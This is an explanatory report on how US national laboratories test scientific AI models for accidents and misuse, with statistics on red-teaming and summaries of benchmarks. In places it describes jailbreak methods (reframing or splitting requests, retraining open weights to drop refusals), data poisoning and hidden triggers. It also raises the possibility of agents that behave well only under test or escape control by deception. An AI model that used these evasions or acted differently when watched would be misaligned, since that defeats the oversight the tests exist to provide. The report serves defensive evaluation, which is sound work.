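# Safety testing of government-built scientific AI models for accidents and misuse

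## Government-built scientific AI models and two kinds of risk

Governments build large AI models, or help to build them, for science and national security. Some of these models answer researchers' questions in text. Others forecast river flows, stand in for slow physics simulations, propose new enzymes or run laboratory equipment. Any of them can cause harm by accident, when the model goes wrong although everyone involved means well, or through misuse, when somebody deliberately uses it to hurt people. Safety testing tries to establish how likely each kind of harm is and how bad it could be. Accidents and misuse call for different tests, and a model that does well on one set can do badly on the other.

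### The Department of Energy and the Genesis Mission

In the United States, the Department of Energy (DOE) leads this work. Its 17 national laboratories, including Argonne, Oak Ridge and Lawrence Berkeley, have the supercomputers, experimental facilities and decades of scientific data that such models need. DOE's duties are unusually broad. They range from energy research to maintaining the nuclear stockpile, as the Institute for Progress notes in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency within DOE, is responsible for the stockpile. DOE therefore both trains models for open science and guards knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons.

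The current effort dates from 24 November 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). In it he made the Secretary of Energy responsible for the Genesis Mission, a national programme to speed up research with AI, and for its shared infrastructure, the American Science and Security Platform. The platform is to combine six things:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
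- AI frameworks, including agents (AI systems that take actions through tools, such as running code or controlling instruments, over many steps)
- predictive models, simulations and design tools
- foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks) for the various scientific fields
- datasets, both open and proprietary
- tools for automated experiments and manufacturing

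DOE had 270 days, until late August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first working version on at least one research challenge.

Three groups are building the platform, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026): the American Science Cloud, which links the laboratories' data and computers; the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which develops models and agents; and teams funded by the NNSA. The department's April 2026 fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, lists plans to train models with up to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and to run hundreds of agents on long scientific tasks, on both classified and open systems.

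Part of this existed by late 2026. DOE showed the platform in a pre-recorded video at a summit in July. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a single sign-on for all partner institutions and a gateway through which scientists can pick a frontier model and start work without waiting for procurement. In November, Oak Ridge opened Lux, the mission's first dedicated supercomputer, to scientific users, with half of its computing time going to Genesis projects, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, said in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that preparing existing datasets for AI still required "a huge amount of effort" and that upgrades to scientific instruments were unfinished. About 15 federal agencies had committed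 more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion, mostly in kind, but Congress had not yet passed the mission's 2027 funding.

The Genesis Mission's first-year cohort has 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). (DOE now writes "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Projects under that name include a simulated twin of a fusion device and software for designing enzymes.) Universities and companies lead many of the projects. In August, when the mission had 278 projects, GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* put the number under DOE or its laboratories at 87. "Government-built" is therefore a loose description that covers both models that laboratory staff train themselves and models that a university team develops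 with federal money, data and computing time.

### What the models put out

The harm a model can do depends heavily on its output, and four types are worth separating.

Language models produce text, such as answers, summaries, code and experimental protocols. For example, the Department of Energy invites outside teams to adapt its Genesis-Science-1 model into laboratory assistants and "scientific copilots". The typical accident with such a model is a fluent answer that is false. In *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, Argonne researchers Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026) mention plausible-sounding chemical compounds that do not exist and flawed protocols that waste months of laboratory time. The typical misuse is coaxing the model into giving instructions for making a hazardous substance.

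A second group of models predicts how a physical system will behave. Many of these are surrogate models, which replace a slow physics simulation with a fast approximation. A high-fidelity fusion simulation can take days or months, as Gil explained in POWER's *The Genesis Mission*; a neural network trained on the output of many such runs makes its prediction thousands of times faster. Brookhaven National Laboratory is building a similar model, Grid FM, to calculate how power flows through the electrical grid 100 times faster. A grid model trained only on ordinary weather could return a precise but badly wrong number in an extreme heat wave, and an operator who trusted it could overload a line. A saboteur could use a fast grid model to test thousands of combinations of line failures and find the one that causes the widest blackout.

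Biological models propose designs for proteins, genetic sequences and other molecules. Among the October awards, a University of Washington team is building tools to design working enzymes, and a San Diego team is expanding a database of RNA structures fivefold for models to learn from. An accident might be a designed protein that works as intended but is also toxic, with nothing in the model's output to indicate it. Misuse would be deliberately designing a toxin or a more dangerous pathogen. LawAI, a legal research group, singled out biology in its commentary on the Genesis order because the same result often serves both medicine and weapons.

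Finally, agents take actions. Lawrence Berkeley leads a project to have AI run particle accelerators, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists robotic laboratories that scientists could operate from anywhere in the country. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that an agent could cause an explosion by setting the wrong reaction parameters. They also describe an attacker who sends a stream of malformed commands through an agent to laboratory robots, which could jam the machinery or make it move dangerously.

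Real projects mix these types. For instance, NNSA and the Department of War plan to pair validated simulations with agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of weapon components. In such a system, an agent can act on a wrong prediction before anyone has checked it.

### Technical risk, misuse risk and tampering

Technical risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm without any person acting maliciously, by producing wrong outputs, failing in unfamiliar conditions, or pursuing something its operators did not want. Misuse risk is the risk that a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. A 2024 request for comment on testing DOE's models, which predates the Genesis Mission, already paired these two risks.

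In tampering, an outsider corrupts a model, its training data or its inputs so that its honest users come to harm. This is neither an accident nor misuse, because someone causes the harm deliberately, but to the user it looks like an ordinary malfunction. For example, someone might slip false property data into the training set of a materials model, which would then recommend unsafe alloys to engineers. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss tampering. Chaturvedi and colleagues cite a study in *Nature Medicine* in which a language model trained on a dataset containing only 0.001% false medical information gave harmful answers but still passed standard medical exams.

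Two communities use the term "technical risk" differently, which causes confusion. People at the national laboratories usually mean error and unreliability. The Department of Energy has its Genesis models team build benchmarks for "robustness, generalizability, scientific validity, and safety", and at least the first three concern whether a model gets things right. Stefan Wild, who leads the evaluation work in ModCon, describes its test suite similarly in Berkeley Lab's *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with the Genesis Mission’s ModCon*, with measures ranging from robustness to several kinds of scientific validity. AI policy groups often mean misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its operators did not intend, and loss of control, in which the operators can no longer correct or stop it.

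The definition above covers both senses, but they do not apply equally to every model. It is hard to see what misalignment would mean for a grid surrogate, which takes in numbers and returns numbers, but it is a serious question for an agent that has a supercomputer account and works unsupervised for days. When a laboratory reports that it has tested a model for technical risk, readers therefore need to know which sense it meant, because checking predictions against measurements does not show whether an agent would stay within its instructions.

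### Reliability, safety and security

Chaturvedi and colleagues use three categories instead of two. They define *reliability* as factual accuracy and reproducibility, *safety* as the prevention of unintentional physical or biological harm, and *security* as protection against malicious or adversarial misuse of scientific knowledge. Failures of reliability, such as a false citation, and failures of safety, such as a wrong instruction that injures a technician, are both technical risks. Security corresponds roughly to protection against misuse.

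The fit is imperfect in a few places. In discussing checks on a model's outputs, the paper extends "security" to cover data protection, such as removing patient identifiers, though a data leak need not involve misuse. Tampering has no heading of its own among the three, although four of the eight kinds of threat in the paper's survey are attacks on training data, reference databases or the training process. It fits best under security, because there is an attacker, but the result is poor reliability. Misalignment is barely covered. By the paper's wording it would count as a safety matter, since no person intends the harm, but the accidents the paper describes are mistakes, and it mentions "emergent, unpredictable behaviors" of agents only in passing.

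The paper mainly criticizes the tests now in use. Common benchmarks check general knowledge, social stereotypes or generic attack phrases, and little of that transfers to a laboratory. A request to "optimize a viral vector for increased transduction" (to make a virus better at carrying genes into cells) could come from a gene therapist or from someone who intends harm, and it takes real knowledge of biology to notice that the request could be dangerous. The paper reports almost no science-specific benchmarks for data poisoning, hidden triggers or attacks that exhaust computing resources. It proposes a design in which teams of AI agents write field-specific attack prompts and layers of filters surround the model. In March 2026 the researchers were still building prototypes and had not measured how well the design works. The paper is useful for its vocabulary and its survey of gaps, but it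 is not evidence that any DOE model is safe or unsafe.

### Four terms from testing

Verification, validation and uncertainty quantification (VVUQ) is the laboratories' established method for deciding whether to trust a simulation, and it also applies to AI models that make physical predictions. Verification checks that the developers built the model correctly, validation checks that its outputs match reality, and uncertainty quantification estimates how far those outputs can be trusted. The hard cases are out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data, such as the heat wave in the grid example. VVUQ addresses only error, and better accuracy can even raise the risk of misuse, because a more accurate grid model is also more useful to a saboteur.

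Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as an adversary and search for harmful behaviour. It can reveal failures but cannot rule them out. The term covers tests of a platform's cyber defences as well as tests of the AI models themselves. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil said in February 2026 that the mission had a red-team element "from day one", referring to simulated AI attacks on the platform's own cyber defences. Chaturvedi and colleagues tested models instead, using adversarial prompts in chemistry, biology and infrastructure to get unsafe answers from GPT-3.5, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those commercial models have since been superseded, and the paper gives a handful of examples without success rates. The work still matters for DOE because its platform gives scientists access to commercial models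 alongside the government's own.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available means, such as textbooks and a search engine. Researchers typically measure it by giving the same task to two groups, only one of which has the model, and comparing the results. An alarming answer does not by itself show how dangerous the model is, because the uplift may be close to zero if the model gives only information found in any library.

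Safeguards stop a model from giving dangerous help: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and limits on access, such as the user vetting that the Genesis order calls for. A filter of the kind Chaturvedi and colleagues propose would allow a request to summarise a drug's side effects but block a request for new chemical structures that ignores toxicity limits. Most safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, known as open weights, anyone can run and alter the model, remove its refusals or leave off its filters, and the developer cannot recall it.

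## The 2024 proposal to test Energy Department models for both risks

In May 2024, under President Biden, DOE announced a predecessor to the Genesis Mission called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST), a plan to build the world's most powerful scientific AI models. David Turk, then deputy energy secretary, compared the goal to a ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry" (Axios, *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative*). The administration asked Congress for $455 million. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy consultant, told Axios he thought the work would need tens of billions over five years.

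*Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a 2024 slide deck by the Argonne computer scientist Rick Stevens, outlines what DOE might build. It shows one foundation model for open science and another for national security, both trained on scientific datasets as well as general text and code. It also lists 11 models for particular fields, including the power grid, biological systems and nuclear security. One of the 11 would interact with human users and manage the other models.

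### DOE's questions

In September 2024, the Department of Energy (DOE) asked the public for advice in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI*. The questions cover data, computing, models, applications, workforce and governance, and two directly concern safety testing. In question 3(a), DOE asked how to weigh the scientific benefits of open-sourcing its models against research security and other national security concerns. In question 3(c), it asked what to consider when red-teaming AI models and testing their safety, with an emphasis on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks.

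Both questions are more about misuse than accidents. National security worries about an open model are mostly about who will download it, and CBRN risk in this context usually means weapons. DOE had reason to emphasize misuse, because Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had made it the lead agency, through the NNSA, for reducing CBRN risks from AI, and the NNSA was already red-teaming models under that order. But several of the models on Stevens's list would help to design or control reactors, particle accelerators and power grids, which can fail badly without an attacker.

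Respondents approached the request differently. Mozilla (2024) stressed the benefits of open source and wanted the programme to be "public" by default, while the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) replied as biosecurity specialists.

### The Center for AI Policy's answer

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, replied in November 2024 to questions 3(a) and 3(c) only. Its *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024) proposes that DOE test for both misuse risks and technical risks, "which occur without malicious actors". It also proposes that DOE adapt its tests to its own circumstances with help from other bodies, such as the government's AI Safety Institute and METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. DOE should then, it says, use the results to decide which parts of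 a model to release and how strictly to apply Know Your Customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking for establishing who a client is before doing business.

Stevens argued that DOE could give regulators expert advice on AI as a "trusted neutral party", because it is independent of the companies they would regulate. DOE lacks that independence when it tests a model it built itself, which strengthens the case for outside partners.

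Under the third proposal, DOE would use test results to decide what to release. For example, if a determined red team gets no useful help with toxic compounds from a chemistry model, DOE could publish the weights. If the red team succeeds, DOE could publish the training code but keep the weights private, giving access only to researchers whose identity and employer it has checked.

Such a rule suits misuse better than accidents, because an identity check can keep out people with bad intentions but does not stop an honest engineer from trusting a wrong number. If a model fails its accuracy tests, DOE would do better to warn users where it is unreliable, require someone to check its outputs, or train it further. Publishing the weights might also help, since outsiders could find more errors. DOE would therefore need to know which risk a model poses, not just how risky it is overall, before choosing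 a restriction.

FASST ended before DOE could try any of this. In December 2024, DOE reopened the comment period until 17 February 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest" in its *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024). By the new deadline, Biden had left office. FASST was still unfunded in November 2024, a bill to authorize it never passed, and the Genesis Mission eventually took its place. Justin Hendrix notes in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* that both programmes were meant to coordinate the national laboratories and their supercomputers and to integrate their datasets. The Genesis Mission is much larger. The White House now describes it as a "whole-of-government initiative" to which other agencies contribute datasets and research facilities, so DOE's 2024 questions about testing now concern those agencies too.

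### What the group meant by technical risk

The Center for AI Policy's definition is broad enough to cover an invented chemical compound or a bad grid forecast, but its examples are narrower. They come from the center's comments on another document, NIST AI 800-1, a voluntary guideline for AI developers from the AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

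The U.S. AI Safety Institute's guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, covers only misuse. The first draft (2024) excludes bias, discrimination and hallucination. A footnote in the second draft (2025) also excludes "accidental AI harms to public safety".

The Center for AI Policy accepted that scope both times but also raised misalignment. It called misalignment an "equally important and parallel" concern in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), it asked for a companion document on technical risks such as misalignment and loss of control. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, also saw a need for guidance on accidents and misalignment.

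The group evidently used "technical risk" in the policy sense, not the laboratories' sense. DOE could therefore have accepted the proposal, checked its models' predictions against measurements, and mistakenly believed it had done what the group wanted.

AI 800-1 would also have covered only some of DOE's models. The institute took its definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's executive order. Such a model must be trained on broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters. A grid model trained on one field's data would usually not qualify, although the institute acknowledges that people can misuse many smaller, specialized models too. Biden's instruction to write such guidelines also exempted AI used in national security systems, which might have excluded the second of Stevens's two large models. The definition does include models that could escape human control through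 deception, which is close to what the Center for AI Policy wanted the institute to cover.

Comments on the guideline's second draft closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A year later, NIST's website still showed only the draft.

### Estimating accidents by sampling

There is a statistical reason to test for accidents and misuse in different ways. Accident risk depends on the mix of questions users are expected to ask a model, each of which has some chance of producing a harmful error. The overall failure rate, p, is the average of those chances, weighted by how often each question comes up. Testers can estimate p from a random sample of questions, much as a pollster estimates support for a candidate from a random sample of voters.

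Suppose testers draw n questions and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance equal to 5% and solving for p gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

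That may not be good enough, because a laboratory assistant that answers a million questions a year could still fail 1,000 times at this rate. To bring the upper limit down to one failure in a million, testers would need about 3 million tests with no failures.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- The test questions resemble real use. Even 3,000 clean tests in ordinary weather reveal little about how a grid model behaves in an extreme heat wave.
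- The tests are independent. If testers write 300 questions and reword each of them ten times, they may have little more than 300 real tests, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 1%.
- The grader recognizes every failure. A grader who misses half of them doubles the limit.

Andrew Keller and colleagues at NIST warned in February 2026 that some ways of computing benchmark scores give invalid estimates of uncertainty or rely on assumptions that evaluators have not recognized.

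### Misuse as a search

Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one success, so its average behaviour does not matter to them. If each attempt works with probability q and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

Take a model that has safely handled 3,000 hazardous requests in testing. By the rule of three, q could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, an attacker's chances grow quickly:

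| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

After 3,000 clean tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on q is the value at which (1 − q)^3,000 equals 5%. At that value, an attacker with 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of success. This is the worst case consistent with the test results at that confidence level, and the true q may be much lower or even zero. To show with 95% confidence that the attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, testers would have to show that q is below about 0.0017%. That takes roughly 175,000 clean tests, or 58 for every attempt the attacker might make.

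Real attackers also do better than the formula suggests, because they read each refusal and change the next request instead of trying at random. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that models trained to decline harmful requests often comply if someone reframes the request or adds text to it. An attacker can also split a dangerous task into parts that look harmless. Anyone who finds a prompt that works can publish it, and others may then succeed on their first try, so evaluators should count attempts across all attackers. If the weights are open, an attacker can retrain the model to stop refusing, and q may then be close to 1. The institute pointed out in its first draft that attackers may also have more time than the evaluators, or equipment and expertise that the evaluators lack.

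A developer that controls access can keep k small by suspending an attacker's account after a few suspicious requests. The attacker must also recognize a correct answer, and a novice may be unable to tell one accurate protocol from many invented ones.

A misuse test therefore also has to be a search, and its conditions differ from those of an accident test. For accidents, testers want typical questions and the version of the model that users will have. For misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute advises evaluators to get the best performance they can out of the model by adjusting prompts, adding software or retraining it. The red team should have a fixed goal and at least as much information about the model as an attacker would. If the team has less time or expertise than a real attacker, the developer can compensate by giving it deeper access or breaking the task into pieces. A laboratory can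 learn very little from these results about how often an honest chemist will get a wrong answer.

The sampling argument works well for ordinary errors but badly for misalignment, which was the Center for AI Policy's main example of a technical risk. An agent that pursues the wrong goal may try many ways around an obstacle, much as a human attacker would. If it can tell a test from real work, it may behave well only in the test, so the sample would not represent real use. Random sampling can also miss tampering that involves a hidden trigger, since ordinary questions are unlikely to contain it. Testers have to search for these problems deliberately, even when nobody is trying to misuse the model.

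### The factors of misuse risk

Getting a dangerous answer is only one step towards doing harm. For a given type of attacker and attack, the expected harm per year that a model adds is roughly a product of four factors:

expected harm = A × S × U × H

- A is the number of serious attempts per year.
- S is the chance that safeguards fail and the attacker gets dangerous help.
- U is the uplift, here the amount by which this help raises the attacker's chance of carrying out the attack.
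- H is the harm that a successful attack does.

This approach simplifies the AI Safety Institute's recommendations. In the second draft of its guidance, the institute advises developers to identify who might misuse a model, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how much the model would help with each task, and what the harm would be. They should then estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, compared with what attackers could already do with other tools.

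Tests of the model can measure S if the red team is comparable to the attacker, but they can measure U only in part. A capability test shows what the model can do, and a controlled trial shows how much it helps people with a safe substitute task, but nobody can ethically run the real attack. A and H depend mostly on factors outside the model. Estimating A requires intelligence about who wants to attack and what resources they have, and H depends on how well society can respond. The institute also notes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than the model does.

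Because the factors multiply, a very small value for any one of them keeps the total small. A red team that breaks a model's safeguards within an hour has shown that S is high, but the model still adds almost no risk if U is close to zero. The factors can also affect one another, since news that a model is easy to trick may attract more attempts.

DOE is better placed than most developers to estimate some of these factors. The institute lists the scarcity and secrecy of weapons expertise as a major obstacle to testing, but DOE has its own nuclear weapons experts. DOE can also lower A by restricting accounts to people it has vetted, although insiders remain a threat. Safeguards around a model are of little use once someone has stolen its weights. Kaushik warned that a model trained on classified data could give adversaries "a single point of attack".

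This much uncertainty makes it hard to judge when a model is safe enough to release. The institute suggests a margin of safety, which should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. Its first draft also advised developers to define an unacceptable level of risk for each threat. The second draft instead advised them to match safeguards to expected capabilities and consider the organization's risk tolerance. The Center for AI Policy objected that companies should decide what is unacceptable before they measure the risk. The center's advice to DOE needs the same condition, because a developer that sets the limit after seeing the results can always choose one that the model meets.

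### The case for a single testing programme

A laboratory director could reasonably object to paying for two testing programmes. Few people can judge whether a proposed chemical synthesis would work, and both programmes would need their time. Much of the work would also overlap, since each programme needs technical questions, software to run the model on them, and experts to grade the answers.

The two risks can also have the same cause. A model that handles unfamiliar inputs badly may make a wrong prediction in a heat wave, and it may also comply with a harmful request because the wording differs from anything in its safety training. An agent with too many permissions is dangerous whether it makes a mistake or someone misdirects it. Fixing such a problem reduces both risks. If separate teams tested for accidents and misuse, neither might look for tampering.

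These are good reasons to share staff, questions and computing time, but not to combine the results. If a model answers 3,000 ordinary questions correctly and then gives a red team serious help with a weapon, the combined failure rate is one in 3,001, or about 0.03%. That rate looks excellent and hides the most important finding. A fix for one risk can also worsen the other. Stricter refusals make misuse harder, but they may also keep safety information from a chemist who needs it.

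The Center for AI Policy asked DOE to consider both risks when testing, without insisting on two programmes. Its first comment to NIST said the institute could either write separate guidelines on misalignment or expand the existing ones. A shared programme would meet the statistical objection as long as each risk had its own test conditions, pass mark and consequences for release. The amount of testing could also vary by model. A river-flow model needs thorough accuracy testing and perhaps a short review of how someone might misuse it. For models with more potential for misuse, the AI Safety Institute recommends starting with automated tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones only if the results are inconclusive or suggest a danger.

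## AuroraGPT and other science language models

AuroraGPT is a project at Argonne National Laboratory to build a language model for science. It is named after Aurora, an Argonne supercomputer with more than 63,000 graphics processors that was to do much of the training. *Language Model Evaluation and Safety for Scientific Tasks* (Madireddy, 2025) describes the goal as a general-purpose scientific model that learns from ordinary text, scientific papers and structured data, and also works with images, tables and equations. Rick Stevens, whose 2024 slides outlined the models DOE might build, leads the planning.

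One of the project's eight groups handles evaluation and safety. Franck Cappello of Argonne leads it with Sandeep Madireddy, also of Argonne, and Bo Li of the University of Chicago. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluation and Safety*, the group tests the models' scientific skill and looks for ways to detect invented answers. It also addresses misuse through red-teaming and safety tests for cybersecurity and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards.

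The group developed its tests on models from OpenAI, Meta and other companies, so the scores below describe those models and not AuroraGPT. Nearly all the models tested date from 2023 or 2024 and newer ones have overtaken them, so the scores are out of date. The methods are still useful for testing a laboratory's own model.

### Four ways to test a research assistant

*EAIRA* ("Evaluating AI models as scientific Research Assistants"; Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's method as of February 2025. Its four parts, from least to most realistic and expensive, are multiple-choice questions, open responses, lab-style experiments and field-style experiments.

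Good multiple-choice questions are hard to write, even though they are easy to grade. For an astronomy test, the team had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 4,425 questions from 885 review articles. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 85% right, and by 2025 Madireddy thought the test was probably too easy to separate the leading models. The models may also have seen the source articles in training. For a broader test called AI4S, the team therefore recruited 140 researchers to write and review questions, and it planned to keep about 70% of new questions private.

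When several experts reviewed the same question, they agreed on whether to accept it only 61% of the time. The small version of Llama 3 scored 20% on the accepted questions, which is what guessing would give with five options. Its score fell from 22% on easy questions to 14% on hard ones, which Cappello and colleagues take as evidence that the experts had rated difficulty correctly. That evidence is weak because each figure has a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

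Open-response tests ask for an explanation or a piece of code. SciCode contains 80 research programming problems, divided into 338 steps. The best models of 2024 could often complete individual steps but solved only 7.7% of the full problems. ALDbench covers atomic layer deposition, a technique for growing very thin films. Seven specialists rated the quality of GPT-4o's answers at 3.7 out of 5 on average. They also found at least five hallucinations, and answers to more specific questions tended to be less accurate. This is worrying for a research assistant, because specialists are likely to ask specific questions.

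In a lab-style experiment, an expert takes one research problem through every stage, from the literature search to the analysis, and gives several models the same prompts. In August 2024, one expert asked how to save a language model's state during training without slowing the training down. A prize-winning conference paper had solved this problem a few months earlier. Perplexity Pro, which can search the web, found the paper and earned an A for its literature search. Claude 3 and Llama 3 405B invented references and got an F.

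The experiment shows where in a project each model fails, which a benchmark score cannot do. It is also slow and narrow, as the first three experiments took about 20 hours of interaction and covered three computing problems, each judged by one expert. Perplexity's high marks at later stages depended heavily on the paper it had found, so they are weak evidence of how it would do on an unsolved problem.

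### The session of 1 November 2024

Field-style experiments record what researchers ask when nobody guides them. On 1 November 2024, Argonne researchers brought their own scientific problems to a session and worked on them with OpenAI's o1-preview, through Argo, the laboratory's gateway to OpenAI's models. The session produced 180 conversations. Afterwards the researchers rated the experience:

- 82% considered such models "very important" or "critical" to their team's success.
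- 59% reported a significant or noticeable gain in productivity.
- 51% compared the model to a PhD student or a postdoc.
- 50% rated its solutions as exceptional or strong.
- 21% found its solutions notably novel or groundbreaking.

Of the four methods, this method comes closest to using a random sample of real questions, which an estimate of accident risk requires. But the participants were volunteers, and they rated whole conversations, not single answers. A researcher can rate a conversation highly without noticing an error in it, so the ratings measure satisfaction and can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

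To find specific weaknesses, the team selected 125 conversations that had usable transcripts and needed PhD-level expertise. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on 29 scientific skills, then summarized its own assessments in batches of 25. The strengths listed for o1-preview in the summary were broad knowledge, clear communication and good hypotheses. The weaknesses were critical evaluation of information, experimental design, causal reasoning and use of evidence.

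Cappello and colleagues present this only as a proof of concept. They warn that language models hallucinate and tend to grade more generously than people do, and they say the results still need human validation. If they are right about generous grading, the reported weaknesses are more reliable than the reported strengths.

A much larger session followed on 28 February 2025, when about 1,500 scientists at nine laboratories worked on more than 2,800 problems and assessed over 15,000 responses. Madireddy reports that the skill scores held up when the team replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with o1. This is somewhat reassuring, but both judges come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors. Comparing the scores with the scientists' own assessments would be a better check.

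### One molecule in several notations

The evaluation group also needed a way to tell whether to trust a particular answer. *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, Hong and Madireddy, 2024) uses a technique from clinical psychology, in which an interviewer asks the same question in different ways to see whether the answers agree.

Chemistry suits this idea because one molecule can have many correct spellings. In SMILES, a notation that writes molecules as strings of characters, ethanol can be CCO or OCC. A chemist knows that these are the same substance. A model that has mostly learned to match strings may treat them differently. The test has five steps:

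1. Write a prompt that contains the molecule in its original notation, a few solved examples and a question, such as whether the molecule is toxic.
2. Use chemistry software to generate other spellings of the same molecule. Ask GPT-4 which spelling it is most confident about interpreting, and put that one into a second prompt.
3. Ask the model each version of the question several times.
4. Measure how much the answers to each version vary.
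5. Compare the two versions.

Step 4 uses entropy, a measure of disagreement. If a fraction P of the answers falls into each group, the entropy is

U = −Σ P log P

Five identical answers give an entropy of 0. With natural logarithms, four "yes" answers and one "no" give about 0.50, and a three-to-two split gives about 0.67. When the answer is itself a molecule, the software first groups answers with similar structures. Variation within one version is called *output uncertainty*, and a difference between the versions is called *input uncertainty*.

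Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 molecules from each of five datasets, asking every question five times:

| Dataset and property | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, rewritten | Entropy, original | Entropy, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACE (blocks a certain enzyme) | 75% | 66% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| BBBP (crosses the blood–brain barrier) | 69% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| ClinTox (toxic in clinical trials) | 82% | 83% | 0.32 | 0.43 |
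| HIV (inhibits the virus) | 91% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Tox21 (toxic in laboratory assays) | 71% | 53% | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Accuracy fell by 17 points on Tox21, although the paper describes the loss of accuracy as slight. Entropy rose on all five datasets. Predicting the product of a chemical reaction was much harder for the models. When the notation changed, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 25% to 7% and GPT-3.5's from 19% to 4%. These figures may make the models look better than they are, because the new notation was the one GPT-4 had rated easiest.

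Entropy is useful only if it is higher for wrong answers. The paper measures this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For properties in the original notation, AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.77, so entropy was only a weak warning of errors. For reactions, it was 0.86 or higher and sometimes reached 1.0. But the scores of 1.0 came from GPT-3.5 on the rewritten reactions, where it got only about four of 100 right, so it is hard to conclude much from them.

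A laboratory can run this test on any model without seeing its internal workings or knowing the right answers. But the test cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong. A model that labels a poison safe five times in both notations has an entropy of zero. Differences in notation also matter for misuse, because a filter that recognizes a dangerous compound under one spelling may miss it under another.

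### ChemRisk

Argonne and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built ChemRisk to measure how much a model knows about potentially dangerous chemistry. Its three parts cover understanding molecules, predicting or designing their properties, and working out how to synthesize them. Cappello and colleagues describe it as a proxy benchmark because it focuses on two properties that matter for energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants.

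The first property is crystal density. Denser energetic materials often perform better. The second is heat of formation, the energy a compound absorbs or releases when it forms from its elements. It helps show how much energy the compound holds and how stable it is. In a typical question, the model receives a molecule in SMILES and picks its measured density from four values.

Predicting these properties is a sensible stand-in for designing an explosive. Chemists have already measured many densities, so a grader can check an answer against a database, whereas testing a proposed new explosive would require making it. The questions also don't reveal a recipe. But density is only a small part of building a weapon. Someone who knows it still needs the ingredients, a synthesis that works and a way to handle the product safely.

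The published results cover GPT-4o and o1, both long superseded, on a subset of the multiple-choice questions. Both models scored 100% in the first part and 60% in synthesis. On properties, GPT-4o scored 40% and o1 100%. Every score is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that each part had very few questions, perhaps as few as five.

It is also unclear whether o1's perfect score is good or bad. A model that accurately predicts density and heat of formation would be useful to a Livermore chemist who designs propellants or needs to know whether a compound is safe to store, but also to somebody trying to make a bomb.

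### SciTrust 2.0 and FORGE

Oak Ridge National Laboratory trained its own science model, FORGE, on the Frontier supercomputer with text from more than 200 million scientific articles. The largest version has 25.6 billion parameters. *SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) compares FORGE with three other science models and three general-purpose commercial ones. Since the researchers also work at Oak Ridge, this is a rare published case of a national laboratory testing its own model for both errors and misuse.

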